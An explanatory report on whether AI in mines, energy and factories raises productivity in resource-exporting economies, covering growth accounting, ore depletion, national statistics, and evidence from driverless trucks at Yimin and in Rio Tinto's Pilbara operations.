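# Can AI in mines, energy production and factories raise productivity in resource-exporting economies?

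## What does productivity mean in a country that exports raw materials?

A resource-exporting economy earns a large share of its export income from minerals, metals, oil, gas or coal. The industries behind those exports now use artificial intelligence (AI) to drive mine trucks, run ore-processing plants and forecast when a pump will fail. Governments have a practical reason to ask whether AI can raise output per worker across a whole country, because they are writing AI strategies and choosing what to support. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the Government of Canada lists energy and natural resources among five priority sectors and expects AI to optimise extraction, although only 12 percent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. Australia's prime minister announced a national AI plan in July 2026. In *AI-Powered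 Industry in Australia* (2026), Howell objected that the announcement left out mining, which is the country's largest export industry and has used automation heavily for about twenty years.

UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, classifies an economy as commodity-dependent when commodities make up more than 60 percent of its merchandise exports. In 2021–2023, 95 of 143 developing economies met this definition, according to *The State of Commodity Dependence 2025* (2025). That count includes farm exporters, so fewer economies depend on ores and fuels alone.

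### Value added and the price problem

Value added is the value of what an industry sells minus the cost of the goods and services it buys. A mine that sells copper for $100 million and spends $40 million on diesel, explosives, electricity, spare parts and outside contractors has a value added of $60 million. Wages, profits and most taxes come out of that sum. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value added of all industries plus taxes on products. Labour productivity is value added per worker, or per hour worked, after removing price changes.

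Removing price changes matters more for a mine than for most businesses. Suppose the copper price rises by 10 percent while the mine's output and everything else stay the same. The mine now sells its copper for $110 million and still spends $40 million, so its value added rises from $60 million to $70 million, an increase of 17 percent.

Mining's value added in Chile rose 20 percent at current prices in 2025, to 44.4 trillion pesos, according to the Banco Central de Chile, the country's central bank. The bank's chained volume series, which values each year's production at the previous year's prices, shows mining output falling by 1.3 percent and copper mining by 2.9 percent. Over the same period, the average copper price rose from $4.15 to $4.51 a pound, according to *Cifras actualizadas de la minería* (2026), from the industry body Consejo Minero. If the number of miners had stayed the same,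 value added per worker at current prices would have risen by a fifth, while labour productivity would have fallen slightly.

The distortion grows over longer periods. Mining's share of Chilean GDP rose from 7.4 percent in 2016 to 14.1 percent in 2021, according to *Medición de Encadenamientos Productivos de la Industria Minera en Chile* (2026), a study by Cochilco, the state copper commission. Chilean mines produced barely 1 percent more copper in 2021 than in 2016, while the price of copper nearly doubled. From 1996 to 2025, the correlation between the copper price and mining's GDP in dollars was 0.984, and Cochilco warns against reading a larger mining share as a proportional rise in real activity.

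A rise in the price of copper makes Chile richer because each tonne pays for more imports. Economists call this an improvement in the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports. The gain doesn't depend on how well the mines run, and it can reverse within a year.

### Splitting growth into equipment and efficiency

Even after the price correction, output per worker can grow for two quite different reasons. Workers may get more equipment, or the same workers and equipment may yield more. Growth accounting separates the two. It starts from a production function, a formula that links output to inputs, most often this one:

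Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is value added at constant prices, K is the stock of capital (trucks, mills, wells, buildings), L is labour, and α is capital's share of income. A is multifactor productivity, output relative to labour and capital combined; many economists call it total factor productivity. Dividing both sides by L gives Y/L = A × (K/L)^α. In growth rates this becomes:

growth of Y/L = growth of A + α × growth of K/L

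Growth of output per worker equals growth of multifactor productivity (A) plus capital's share of income times the growth of capital per worker. Statisticians can measure or estimate everything in that equation except A, so they calculate its growth as the remainder. That remainder includes the effects of better technology and management, along with any errors in measuring the other terms.

Labour productivity can rise much more than multifactor productivity. In an invented example, a mine with a capital share of 0.6 buys driverless trucks. Its workforce falls from 100 to 80, its capital stock grows by 10 percent, and its output and purchased supplies stay the same. Labour productivity rises by 25 percent, but most of that gain comes from a 37.5 percent increase in capital per worker. Multifactor productivity rises by only about 3 percent. Both productivity figures are correct, but a company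 that reports output per employee will cite the larger one. The result for the country also depends on what the 20 workers who left the mine do next.

Two features of resource industries make the formula harder to use. The first is resource rent, the income from a deposit beyond what is needed to pay for labour, capital and inputs. National accountants usually calculate capital's share, α, as all income that does not go to labour, so in a mine or oil field it includes this rent. The accounts therefore count income from the deposit as income from machines.

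Leaving the deposit out of the equation also distorts the measure on the output side. When the ore grade (the share of an ore's weight that is the wanted metal) declines, a mine has to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal, so measured multifactor productivity falls even if the mine is better run than before. Consejo Minero publishes a measure for Chilean copper that also removes the effect of falling grades. This correction is sensible, but it means that two figures with the same name can move in different directions for the same mines.

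### Large exports, few workers

Official statistics measure the resource sector in different ways. For Australia, the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Composition of the Australian Economy* (2026) gives resources as a share of all exports, including services. The government's commodity forecast, *Resources and Energy Quarterly June 2026* (Thurtell, Pota and colleagues, 2026), puts the sector at about two-thirds of merchandise exports and 11 percent of GDP. Howell's figure for mining, 75 percent of exports, is higher than both official measures. The employment figure comes from Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency. Colombia's numbers come from *Minería en cifras* (2026), a bulletin from the state planning unit, UPME, and cover coal, gold, nickel and emeralds but not oil, which Colombia also exports. The only figure for Ecuador counts direct mining jobs and comes from *Perspectivas económicas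 del entorno minero en Ecuador*, published by the business magazine Ekos.

| Country and year | Share of exports | Share of GDP or output | Share of employment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, latest at February 2026 | 57.4% | 9.9% | 2.1% | Reserve Bank of Australia; Jobs and Skills Australia |
| Chile, 2025 | 59% | 13.1% | – | Consejo Minero; Cochilco |
| Colombia (without oil), 2024 | 25.4% | 1.1% | – | UPME |
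| Ecuador, October 2025 | – | – | 0.5% | Ekos |

Dashes mark missing figures. Australia has all three figures, which show the usual pattern of a large, rich mining sector. Mining produces 9.9 percent of output with 2.1 percent of workers, so value added per worker is about 4.7 times the national average. The gap in value added per hour is somewhat smaller, because only 5 percent of Australian miners work part-time. Chile would show a similar pattern under any plausible estimate of its number of miners. Even if mining employed 5 percent of all Chilean workers, its value added per worker in 2025 would have been 2.6 times the national average.

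High value added per worker in mining reflects more than miners' skill, and only part of it goes to their pay. Median weekly earnings in Australian mining are $2,832, against $1,741 across all industries, according to Jobs and Skills Australia. Miners therefore earn 1.6 times as much, while value added per worker is 4.7 times as high. The rest goes mainly to the owners of the equipment and those with a claim on the deposit, including shareholders and governments. Because wages are a small share of value added, AI that keeps expensive equipment running longer or extracts more metal from the same ore offers larger potential gains than AI that replaces staff.

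Colombia is an exception, with mining bringing in a quarter of its export income but only about 1 percent of its GDP. The two shares can differ this much because exports are measured at full sales value, GDP measures only value added, and most of what a country produces is not exported. Prices also affect the GDP share. UPME's figure is 1.1 percent at constant prices, while ACM (2026), the Colombian mining association, puts the share at 1.6 percent for 2025 and attributes its rise to international prices. By either measure, Colombia's mining sector is too small to do much for average productivity, even though the country depends heavily on minerals for foreign currency.

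These shares change over time. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Composition of the Australian Economy Snapshot* (2025) put mining at 12.2 percent of output, and a year later the figure was more than two percentage points lower. Direct jobs also understate how many people work for the industry. Cochilco estimates that in 2023 each direct mining job in Chile, including contractors, was linked to 2.4 jobs in other sectors. The method assumes that inputs stay in fixed proportion to output and that technology does not change, so it describes the current links between sectors but does not predict how automation would affect suppliers.

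### What counts as industrial AI

Industrial AI means systems that learn from data to predict, recommend or decide within physical production. When the US Census Bureau surveyed American plants about the year 2021, it needed a definition that factory managers would recognise. It chose "a machine-based system that can perceive and learn about its environment" and then makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards an objective set by humans. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked with the bureau on the questions, explain in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that the definition mentions human objectives because respondents resisted the idea of machines choosing their own.

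The survey asked about AI in two ways, because managers may not know that software they bought contains it. One set of questions covered business functions, such as quality control, equipment maintenance, production scheduling and logistics. The other named technologies, including machine vision, automated guided vehicles and AI-enabled robots. Combining the answers, McElheran and colleagues estimate that about 23 percent of plants used some form of AI by 2021. That was before the spread of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

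Industrial AI differs from fixed automation in that it learns. A conveyor that stops when a sensor trips and a robot arm that repeats a programmed path both follow rules an engineer wrote, and they will keep doing the same thing until someone reprograms them. A maintenance system that learns from vibration records of past pump failures can improve its forecasts as new records come in. In the survey, predictive analytics, an older family of forecasting tools, was a separate category.

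Office software that drafts contracts or checks invoices may save a mining company money, but the amount of metal it produces depends on trucks, mills and wells. Mistakes in running this equipment are also harder to correct than mistakes in a document, because a badly chosen mill speed sends metal out with the waste.

Much of the technology in mines is a borderline case under the definition. Howell writes that Australian mining has used AI-enabled technology for at least two decades, but describes the driverless trucks that the mining company Rio Tinto began testing in 2008 as vehicles programmed to navigate with sensors, GPS and radar. A truck that follows programmed routes would not clearly pass the Census test. Advanced process control, software that continuously adjusts a plant's settings using a model of how the plant responds, passes only if the model learns from new data. Productivity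 gains from older installations are therefore evidence about automation in general, and only partly about AI.

### From the deposit to the factory

Copper production includes most of the stages where these systems operate. Geologists locate a deposit and map its grades. At the mine, drills bore holes for explosives, shovels load the broken rock, and trucks haul ore to the plant and waste rock to dumps. The processing plant crushes and grinds the ore, then separates the copper minerals from the rest in tanks of frothing water. The resulting powder, called concentrate, still contains a good deal of iron and sulphur. A smelter melts the concentrate, a refinery purifies the metal, and factories turn it into wire, pipes and machine parts. Some ores take a shorter route, in which acid dissolves the copper and an electric current deposits it as nearly pure sheets called cathodes.

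Chile takes most of its copper through only the early stages of this chain. According to Consejo Minero, the country produced 5.4 million tonnes in 2025, of which 64 percent ended up as unsmelted concentrate, 21 percent was made into cathodes by the acid route, and 15 percent went through Chilean smelters.

Other materials skip or replace some stages. Iron ore from Western Australia needs relatively little treatment before trains take it to port. Oil and gas come up through wells, pass through equipment that separates them from water and each other, and go on to refineries, gas-liquefaction plants or chemical works. Power stations burn some of the gas and coal to supply electricity to the rest of the chain.

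The stage of production also determines which sector's statistics record a productivity gain. Jobs and Skills Australia's definition of mining covers exploration and extraction, including oil and gas. Stand-alone smelters, oil refineries and chemical works generally count as manufacturing, so a better-run refinery raises measured productivity in manufacturing, not in mining. Manufacturing makes up 5.7 percent of output in Australia and about 9 percent of GDP in Chile, and much of it, such as food processing, is unrelated to minerals.

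## Why has mining productivity stagnated while its technology improved?

Mining companies have spent decades buying larger trucks, better sensors and more automated equipment, yet their measured productivity has fallen. McKinsey's December 2025 article *Unearthing a new era of innovation in mining* cites OECD data in which mining productivity fell by half between 1997 and 2023, an average decline of about 2.6 percent a year. Manufacturing productivity more than doubled over the same period.

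McKinsey sells advice to mining companies, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem. It has also changed its view of recent years. Its *Global Materials Perspective 2025* (2025) described a recovery of 1 percent a year since 2018 and credited automation and digital technology. In October 2026, McKinsey reported that productivity was stagnating again. Labour productivity had edged up, but capital productivity, meaning output relative to the equipment and structures in use, had pulled down the total. The reasons it gave included deeper pits and declining ore grades, which increase the capital a mine needs just to keep producing.

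### What official statistics show

Australian figures support the pessimistic account. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Estimates of Industry Multifactor Productivity* (2026) shows that mining's multifactor productivity fell 3.3 percent in 2024–25, the fifth annual fall in a row and the largest in any industry that year. Value added fell 1.1 percent while hours worked rose 5.6 percent and capital input rose 1.5 percent, so labour productivity fell by 6 to 7 percent. Multifactor productivity fell only about half as much because these figures imply that labour has a weight of about a sixth in the calculation.

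The bureau attributes the result mainly to bad weather, which disrupted coal, iron ore and gas production and forced mines to use extra labour to restore operations. A single year like this is poor evidence about technology. Still, mining's lower productivity took 1.0 percentage point off labour productivity growth in the market sector, the part of the economy for which the bureau publishes these estimates. The shift of working hours into mining added back 0.7 points, because an hour of work in mining still produces far more value than an hour in most other industries.

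Canada's record is more mixed. Labour productivity in mining and oil and gas extraction fell by 1.1 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Statistics Canada's *Labour productivity and related measures, by business sector industry*, and by another 1.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Statistics Canada, 2026). But labour productivity in oil and gas extraction alone grew by 12.1 percent from 2019 to 2024 (Statistics Canada, May 2026). Mining, oil and gas was also one of the few Canadian sectors whose multifactor productivity did not decline in 2023, according to the Government of Nova Scotia's *Canada Multifactor Productivity Growth, 2023* (2025). Multifactor productivity in Canadian business as a whole fell by 1.7 percent that year.

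Chile's productivity commission, CNEP, estimates that multifactor productivity across the whole economy grew by 0.6 percent in 2024 and 0.5 percent in 2025, according to Temas Públicos' *Informe de Productividad 2025* (2026), a bulletin from a Chilean think tank. The five-year average is still negative, at –0.3 percent a year. CNEP suggests that automation and faster export growth may explain the recent improvement. Export volume grew by only 0.3 percent a year between 2009 and 2023, then by 6.6 percent in 2024 and an estimated 4.6 percent in 2025.

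These estimates can change a good deal. CNEP's *Productivity in Chile remains stagnant* (2025) first put productivity growth for 2024 between –0.2 and 0.1 percent, well below the later figure. The range was the same with and without mining, so by that estimate mining had little effect on the national figure.

Official statistics are thus consistent with McKinsey's findings for Australia, but they don't show a uniform decline across resource-exporting economies. They also don't explain why better equipment has had so little visible effect on productivity.

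### Poorer ore requires more work

Companies usually mine their richest and most accessible deposits first, because they are the most profitable. Later production comes from ore that is poorer, deeper, more remote or harder to process. Economists call this depletion, and it can begin long before a country runs out of a mineral.

Simple arithmetic shows the effect of a lower ore grade:

tonnes of ore per tonne of metal = 1 ÷ (ore grade × recovery)

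A mine that recovers 90 percent of the copper in its ore needs 111 tonnes of ore to produce a tonne of copper at a grade of 1.0 percent, and 185 tonnes at a grade of 0.6 percent. At the lower grade, it has to drill, blast, haul and crush 67 percent more ore for the same amount of copper. If each worker handles as much ore as before, copper output per worker falls by 40 percent. To prevent this, the mine would have to raise the amount of ore handled per worker by 67 percent, which takes about 26 years at 2 percent a year.

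The last column of this table assumes an invented cost of $50 to mine and process each tonne of ore.

| Ore grade | Ore needed per tonne of copper | Cost per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 111 tonnes | $5,600 |
| 0.8% | 139 tonnes | $6,900 |
| 0.6% | 185 tonnes | $9,300 |
| 0.4% | 278 tonnes | $13,900 |

When ore grade falls, value added falls by a larger percentage. The copper mine from the previous section sells $100 million of copper and buys $40 million of supplies. If its grade drops by 10 percent while it digs the same amount of rock, its sales at constant prices fall to $90 million, but its supplies still cost $40 million. Value added falls from $60 million to $50 million, or 17 percent. Measured multifactor productivity also falls by 17 percent, even though the workers and machines have done the same work.

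Falling grade is only one way deposits get worse. *Productivity in the Mining Industry* (Topp, Soames and colleagues, 2008), a staff paper from the Australian government's Productivity Commission, describes several others. Open-cut coal mines had to remove more earth and rock for each tonne of coal. At Mount Isa in Queensland, the lead and zinc minerals became finer-grained during the 1980s, and the processing plant's performance dropped sharply. Oil fields lose pressure as they empty, so the same platform produces less oil each year. Australian oil production peaked in 2000–01 and then fell quickly as the three largest producing regions declined.

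The extra effort can be seen in physical inputs, without calculating productivity. Leitch (2026), in *Productivity has been weak. Mining and construction are the main culprits*, first noticed the problem in Australian coal from diesel use per saleable tonne, which has risen by about 70 percent.

### New mines and high prices

Mining investment also distorts productivity figures for several years. Statisticians generally count a new mine as capital during construction, before it produces anything. Topp and colleagues estimate that projects take an average of about three years from their start to reach near-normal output. If capital has a weight of 0.8 in the calculation and an investment boom increases the capital stock by 10 percent before any new ore arrives, measured multifactor productivity falls by about 7 percent, even though every existing mine runs as well as before. The loss should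 reverse when the new mines reach full production.

This delay can explain a few bad years, but not a decline that lasts for decades. The explanation also holds only if the new projects produce as much as their owners expected. According to McKinsey, heavy investment from the early 2000s to the early 2010s brought only limited growth in production. The Productivity Commission's *Annual productivity bulletin 2026* (2026) finds that capital productivity in Australia's market sector has fallen by more than 18 percent since 1995, mostly during the mining boom.

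High prices also lower productivity by making poorer deposits worth mining. At the average copper price of 2025, about $9,940 a tonne, a hypothetical mine with costs of $50 per tonne of ore and 90 percent recovery could break even on ore containing 0.56 percent copper. By mid-2026 the price had risen above $13,500, according to McKinsey. At $13,500, the mine could break even on ore containing 0.41 percent copper, which takes 36 percent more digging and processing for each tonne of copper.

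Owners also reopen closed mines and keep old ones open longer. Mines that already run near capacity can raise output quickly only by using more labour and supplies per tonne. All of this can be profitable and make the country richer while productivity falls. When prices drop, the mines with the highest costs tend to close first, which raises the industry's average productivity without improvement at the mines that stay open.

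### Separating the causes

Topp and colleagues tried to measure how much of Australia's poor record came from depletion and investment delays. They built an index of mining "yield" from three kinds of data: ore grades for most metals, the share of raw coal that mines could sell, and the flow of oil and gas from existing fields. They weighted each industry by its share of the value of production. Their calculation starts from this formula:

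multifactor productivity = (raw production × yield – purchased supplies) ÷ combined labour and capital

They removed the effect of changes in yield from the top line to estimate how productivity would have moved if the deposits had stayed the same. They then adjusted for the three-year delay between investment and output, and attributed the rest to all other factors.

Between 2000–01 and 2006–07, Australian mining's multifactor productivity fell by 24.3 percent. The study divides the change as follows:

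| Cause | Contribution, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Depletion | –24.2 |
| Delay between investment and output | –8.1 |
| All other factors | +8.0 |
| Total | –24.3 |

Depletion accounted for most of the decline in the first years of the period, and investment delays for most of it towards the end. The remaining 8 percent gain amounts to about 1.3 percent a year. That figure combines gains from better technology and management with losses from bad weather, congested ports and railways, and rushing to increase production during a boom.

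From 1974–75 to 2006–07, conventional multifactor productivity in Australian mining grew by only 0.01 percent a year. Topp and colleagues estimate that it grew by 2.5 percent a year after removing the effect of depletion, and by 2.3 percent after also removing the effect of investment delays, which is enough to double productivity over the period. They attribute the improvement to changes such as more open-cut mining, larger and more automated equipment, better underground methods and horizontal drilling for oil. Worsening deposits cancelled almost all of these gains in the official figures.

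The estimate could be too high or too low. It assumes that mines would have used the same labour, capital and supplies if yields had not fallen. This is reasonable for an oil platform, where most costs are fixed, but if lower yields also reduced the use of inputs, the method overstates depletion. The estimate also leaves out deeper pits and the extra rock above coal seams, and it makes no adjustment for iron ore because the statistics count tonnes of ore rather than iron content. These omissions make it too low. Part of the fall in yield may also come from companies choosing poorer deposits when prices were high, so the 24.2 points may combine the unavoidable loss of good ore with a response to the boom that could later reverse.

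### Counting the deposit as an input

Another approach adds the deposit to the growth-accounting equation, alongside labour and capital, and takes resource rent out of capital's share of income:

growth of A = growth of Y – s_L × growth of L – s_K × growth of K – s_N × growth of N

Y, L, K and A have the same meanings as before: value added, labour, capital and multifactor productivity. N is the contribution of the natural resource, which falls as deposits get worse. The weights s_L, s_K and s_N are the shares of income that go to labour, equipment and the deposit, and they add up to one. Subtracting the conventional equation from this one gives the size of the error:

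adjusted growth – conventional growth = s_N × (growth of K – growth of N)

If the deposit accounts for 30 percent of income, the capital stock grows by 4 percent a year and the resource input shrinks by 2 percent a year, adjusted productivity growth is 1.8 percentage points a year higher than the conventional figure (0.3 × (4 + 2)). The gap is largest where rents are high, investment is growing and the ore is getting worse, conditions that often occur together in a mining boom.

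N is hard to measure because ore in the ground varies in quality. Counting the metal that a company expects to recover would confuse the input with the output. Exploration spending is also a poor substitute. When Topp and colleagues wrote, Australia's statisticians gave all such spending a life of 34 years, whether explorers had found a rich deposit, a poor one or nothing. Resource rent can help to set N's weight, but using it as the quantity would hide cases where a mine wastes part of its deposit. Topp and colleagues adjusted output instead, and expected this to give similar results to measuring N directly.

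A member of that team later extended the work in *Australia's mining productivity paradox* (Zheng and Bloch, 2010), which derives a formula relating measured productivity growth to "true" growth. But the official statistics still don't count the deposit as an input. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Estimates of Industry Multifactor Productivity methodology* (2026) lists only labour and capital, so the five recent annual falls in measured productivity include any effect of depletion.

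### Depletion is not the whole story

Lower ore grades do not fully explain mining's weak productivity. McKinsey's *Productivity in mining operations* introduced an index that counts the total rock and ore a mine moves instead of the metal it sells, so a lower grade or a higher share of waste rock does not reduce measured output. The index also adjusts for inflation in the cost of fuel, explosives and other inputs. It still fell by 3.5 percent a year over the decade to 2013, or 28 percent in total, with declines at most companies and in the main mining regions.

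This seems to conflict with the positive residual in the Australian study, although the two studies cover different mines and only partly overlapping years. McKinsey's figures suggest that the index fell because companies paid far more for equipment and supplies. In McKinsey's sample, the amount of material moved grew by 14.8 percent a year and the number of workers by 6.6 percent, so each worker moved about 8 percent more material every year. But capital spending rose by 36.8 percent a year and operating spending by 18.1 percent. McKinsey blames managers who put volume ahead of cost while prices were high.

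Some of that decline may reflect geology and timing. Moving a tonne of rock out of a deeper pit takes more fuel and truck time, whatever its grade. The index also began to recover in regions where companies had cut investment and large new projects had started producing, as would be expected if output lags investment. But it is hard to blame a fall this large on depletion alone. Poor management of investment and supplies is another plausible cause, and better software for haul trucks would not have fixed it.

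### The right comparison for AI

Comparing a mine's output before and after it installs AI can hide the AI's benefit if the ore grade falls at the same time. Suppose a system that controls the processing plant raises copper output from any given ore by 3 percent. In the same year, the ore grade drops by 4 percent and nothing else changes. The mine produces 1.03 × 0.96 = 0.989 times as much copper as the year before, a decrease of 1.1 percent. Without the system, output would have fallen by 4 percent.

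A simple before-and-after comparison can also overstate the technology's benefit. If an Australian mine installed AI during the storms of 2024–25 and production recovered the following year, the comparison would credit the software for gains that came from better weather. The same error occurs when a mine reaches a richer part of its deposit or a project from an earlier investment boom begins producing.

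Measuring AI's effect on a mine's productivity means comparing the mine with how it would have performed in the same conditions without AI. Nobody can observe that, but engineers can get close by switching a control system on and off while a plant processes similar ore. Where this is impractical, as with a whole fleet of driverless trucks, analysts can compare similar sites or adjust for ore grade, rock hardness, haul distance and weather. A company's claim that output rose after it adopted AI is weak evidence of AI's effect unless the company has made a comparison or adjustment like these.

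Even a good comparison has to account for changes in which ore a mine processes. Suppose copper sells for $10,000 a tonne, recovery is 90 percent and AI cuts the cost of mining and processing from $50 to $45 per tonne of ore. The lowest copper grade that breaks even falls from 0.56 to 0.50 percent. The mine can now profit from rock it would have left in the ground or dumped as waste. Processing this rock adds to the country's output, but lowers the average grade and can reduce copper output per worker. To measure the technology's effect on efficiency, an analyst has to compare results from the same ore and count the value of the additional ore separately.

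National income still depends on what the mines produce. If depletion lowers mining productivity by 2.5 percent a year, roughly the Australian average found by Topp and colleagues, and AI raises it by 1 percent a year, measured productivity will continue to fall by about 1.5 percent a year. The country is better off than it would be without AI, but its mines need other improvements to keep productivity from falling.

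## What have driverless trucks, trains and drills done for mines?

The evidence on driverless trucks, the best-known kind of mine automation, is weaker than their long history would suggest, because a mine can't easily switch a fleet on and off to compare the results. Haulage is an attractive target for automation because it can make up as much as half of a mine's operating costs, according to *OpenMines* (2024), which describes a simulator for testing truck-dispatch software. Open pits also suit driverless vehicles because little blocks the satellite signal and the owner decides who may use the roads.

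### How autonomous haulage works

A driverless truck must locate itself, follow a route, detect obstacles and receive a destination. At Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, the trucks follow preset GPS courses along haul roads and through intersections. A central controller and a supervisory system replace the driver, and each truck receives the location, speed and direction of every other vehicle.

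A newer system, YuGong, relies more on the truck's own sensors. *Autonomous mining through cooperative driving and operations enabled by parallel intelligence* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes building the system and testing it at Yimin, an open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Each truck combines satellite positioning with inertial sensors, which track its movements from its acceleration and turning. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect rocks, people and other vehicles. Roadside cameras and lidar cover blind spots. The truck also carries a detailed map of slopes, road edges and speed limits, which the system updates as digging changes the pit.

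On a typical trip, the truck drives to its assigned shovel, waits its turn and reverses to a loading point. A sensor on the shovel's arm gives the bucket's exact position. The full truck then drives to the dump, reverses to the edge and tips its load. It stops if a person steps into its path, and plans a route around them if they stay there. In snow or heavy dust it drives more slowly.

Dispatch software gives each truck a new destination whenever it finishes loading or dumping, as *Digging for Decision Trees* (2024) explains. The nearest shovel is often a poor choice, because several trucks may already be waiting there while another shovel stands idle. Researchers at the University of Sydney, working with Rio Tinto, use Monte Carlo tree search for this problem, a method also used in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. It simulates many possible sequences of assignments and uses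 most of its computing time on the promising ones.

People supervise the trucks remotely. Controllers in Perth oversee Rio Tinto's 17 iron ore mines in the Pilbara, about 1,500 km away, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*. The YuGong system adds a simulated copy of the mine that runs slightly ahead of real time. If the simulated truck hits a slope or rolls over, the system stops the real one.

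Only some of these parts learn from data. In YuGong, neural networks recognise roads and vehicles in camera images, and another network predicts how a truck will respond to steering and braking commands. The dispatch software improves by trial and error in the simulated mine. But engineers set the speed limits and decided that central scheduling commands override a truck's own choices. Because parts of it learn, YuGong meets the US Census Bureau's definition of AI. The learning also means that YuGong needs fine-tuning with local data at each new mine, a start-up process that Chen and colleagues call cumbersome.

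### The Yimin test

Chen and colleagues ran five driverless trucks, each able to carry 220 tonnes, with one electric shovel and a bulldozer. They compared this fleet with human-driven operation at the mine and published the results in *Communications Engineering*.

| Measure | Human drivers | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Average loading time | 300 seconds | 265 seconds |
| Average unloading time | 180 seconds | 162 seconds |
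| Maximum speed, empty | 30 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Maximum speed, full | 30 km/h | 33 km/h |
| Maximum trips per truck per day | 26 | 35 |

The driverless trucks could make 35 trips a day, up from 26 with drivers, an increase of 35 percent. They also used over 12 percent less fuel per tonne. Part of the increase in trips comes from longer working hours, because human crews lost two hours a day to shift changes. If drivers worked the other 22 hours, each trip took them about 51 minutes, compared with about 41 minutes for a driverless truck running all 24 hours. On that assumption, working hours rose by 9 percent and trips per hour by 23 percent.

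Faster loading and unloading saved less than one of those ten minutes. Higher speed limits probably saved most of the rest, since they would cut about seven minutes from a trip driven entirely at maximum speed. Much of the measured gain may therefore depend on the mine allowing driverless trucks to go faster than trucks with drivers.

This is the best published comparison of its kind, but the fleet had only five trucks, the trip counts are daily maximums rather than averages, and the results have no margins of error. They cover trips, times and fuel, but not how much coal the mine produced. Waytous, one of the institutions behind the study, supplies autonomous mining technology.

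Yimin is better known for a different fleet, the 100 driverless electric trucks it introduced in May 2025, which carry 90 tonnes each. Global Mining Review's *World's first fleet of 100 5G-A autonomous electric mining trucks launched* reports a claim made at the launch that each truck achieves 120 percent of the efficiency of a truck with a driver. That figure was announced the day the fleet started work, so it can't describe long-term performance. The journal study can't confirm it either, because it was published a year earlier and tested other trucks.

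### What the mining companies report

Rio Tinto, which has the longest record, estimated that in 2017 each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more than a conventional truck, and that loading and hauling cost about 15 percent less per unit. For a truck that previously worked 6,000 hours a year, the extra time would be an increase of nearly 12 percent. Most of it plausibly comes from skipping breaks and shift changes.

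Rio Tinto did not explain in that announcement how it calculated these figures, or whether it included the cost of the automation equipment. The two groups of trucks also seem to have done different work. By the company's other numbers, driverless trucks made up about 20 percent of its Pilbara fleet but moved about a quarter of the material, so each moved roughly a third more than a conventional truck. Extra hours alone would not produce a gap that large. Larger trucks, shorter routes or less queuing might, but only less queuing could be a benefit of automation.

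The figures also vary from year to year. iTnews' *Rio Tinto IT investment unlocks cost, productivity gains* covered an earlier announcement that put the trucks' productivity advantage at 12 percent and the cost saving at 13 percent. For 2016, the company reported 1,000 extra hours per truck and a 15 percent lower cost, according to Engineering News' *Rio's autonomous haul service to be fully integrated by 2018*. A year later the advantage in hours was 30 percent smaller, but the cost saving was the same. The advantage in hours may have shrunk because Rio Tinto automated its most suitable sites first, or because its conventional trucks improved.

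Even if automation cuts loading and hauling costs by 15 percent, the saving for the whole mine is smaller. Total operating costs fall by 7.5 percent if loading and hauling account for half of them, and by 4.5 percent if they account for 30 percent. The company gets this saving only once for each truck it automates. Topp and colleagues estimate that ore depletion lowered Australian mining productivity by about 2.5 percent a year over the long run, so a 7.5 percent saving would offset roughly three years of depletion.

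Recent company reports cover the size of driverless fleets more than their productivity. Rio Tinto now has more than 360 driverless trucks in the Pilbara, about 84 percent of its fleet there, according to the BBC. At Hancock Iron Ore's Roy Hill mine, 78 trucks converted to run without drivers have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to statements by Hancock and the equipment maker Epiroc in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). BHP and Fortescue, the other large Pilbara producers, also run big driverless fleets. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) ranks BHP just ahead of Rio Tinto by number of driverless trucks worldwide.

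Tonnage totals show that driverless trucks work reliably on a large scale, but the totals can't show a gain without a comparison with conventional trucks. Rio Tinto's decision to keep automating until most of its fleet was driverless is better evidence, because the company knows its own costs and presumably found the trucks profitable. But they could be profitable mainly because they save on high wages, without moving much more rock.

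### Why a truck's gain need not be the mine's gain

A mine is a chain of stages, and over a long period it can produce no more than its slowest stage allows:

mine output = the smallest of (drilling, loading, hauling, processing and transport capacity)

The Yimin test shows how quickly automating trucks can make another stage of mining the bottleneck. The five driverless trucks carried up to 175 loads a day between them, which took the shovel about 13 hours to fill at 265 seconds per load. Ten such trucks could carry 350 loads, but those would take almost 26 hours to fill, so the shovel would limit them to 326 a day. Ten human-driven trucks making 26 trips each would carry 260 loads, so automating them would increase the rock moved by 25 percent, instead of the 35 percent possible if the shovel could keep up.

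The same thing happens further along the chain. Suppose 50 trucks bring 100,000 tonnes of ore a day to a processing plant that can handle 105,000. Automation raises the trucks' capacity by 15 percent, to 115,000 tonnes. The plant processes 5 percent more ore than before, and the other 10,000 tonnes a day pile up outside it. After a year, the pile would hold 3.65 million tonnes of ore that the company has paid to dig and move but can't yet sell.

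| Plant capacity, tonnes a day | Ore processed before | Ore processed after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0% |
| 105,000 | 100,000 | 105,000 | 5% |
| 120,000 | 100,000 | 115,000 | 15% |

Forty-six driverless trucks could supply the plant, so instead of letting the pile grow, a sensible manager would sell four trucks or use them to clear waste rock above ore that the mine plans to extract later. Either choice has value, but in the current year the benefit would be lower costs or preparation for future production rather than higher sales. A company can therefore truthfully report that its trucks are 15 percent more productive while the mine sells only 5 percent more metal.

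### Trains and drills

The slowest stage of Pilbara iron ore mining may be the journey to the coast, because the ore needs little processing. Rio Tinto spent $940 million on AutoHaul, a driverless railway with about 200 locomotives and more than 1,700 km of track. Its 2.4 km trains were carrying ore from 16 mines to two ports when the state government celebrated the rollout, according to the Government of Western Australia's *McGowan Government congratulates Rio Tinto on AutoHaul*. They have since travelled more than 7 million km, according to Rio Tinto's *Automation*.

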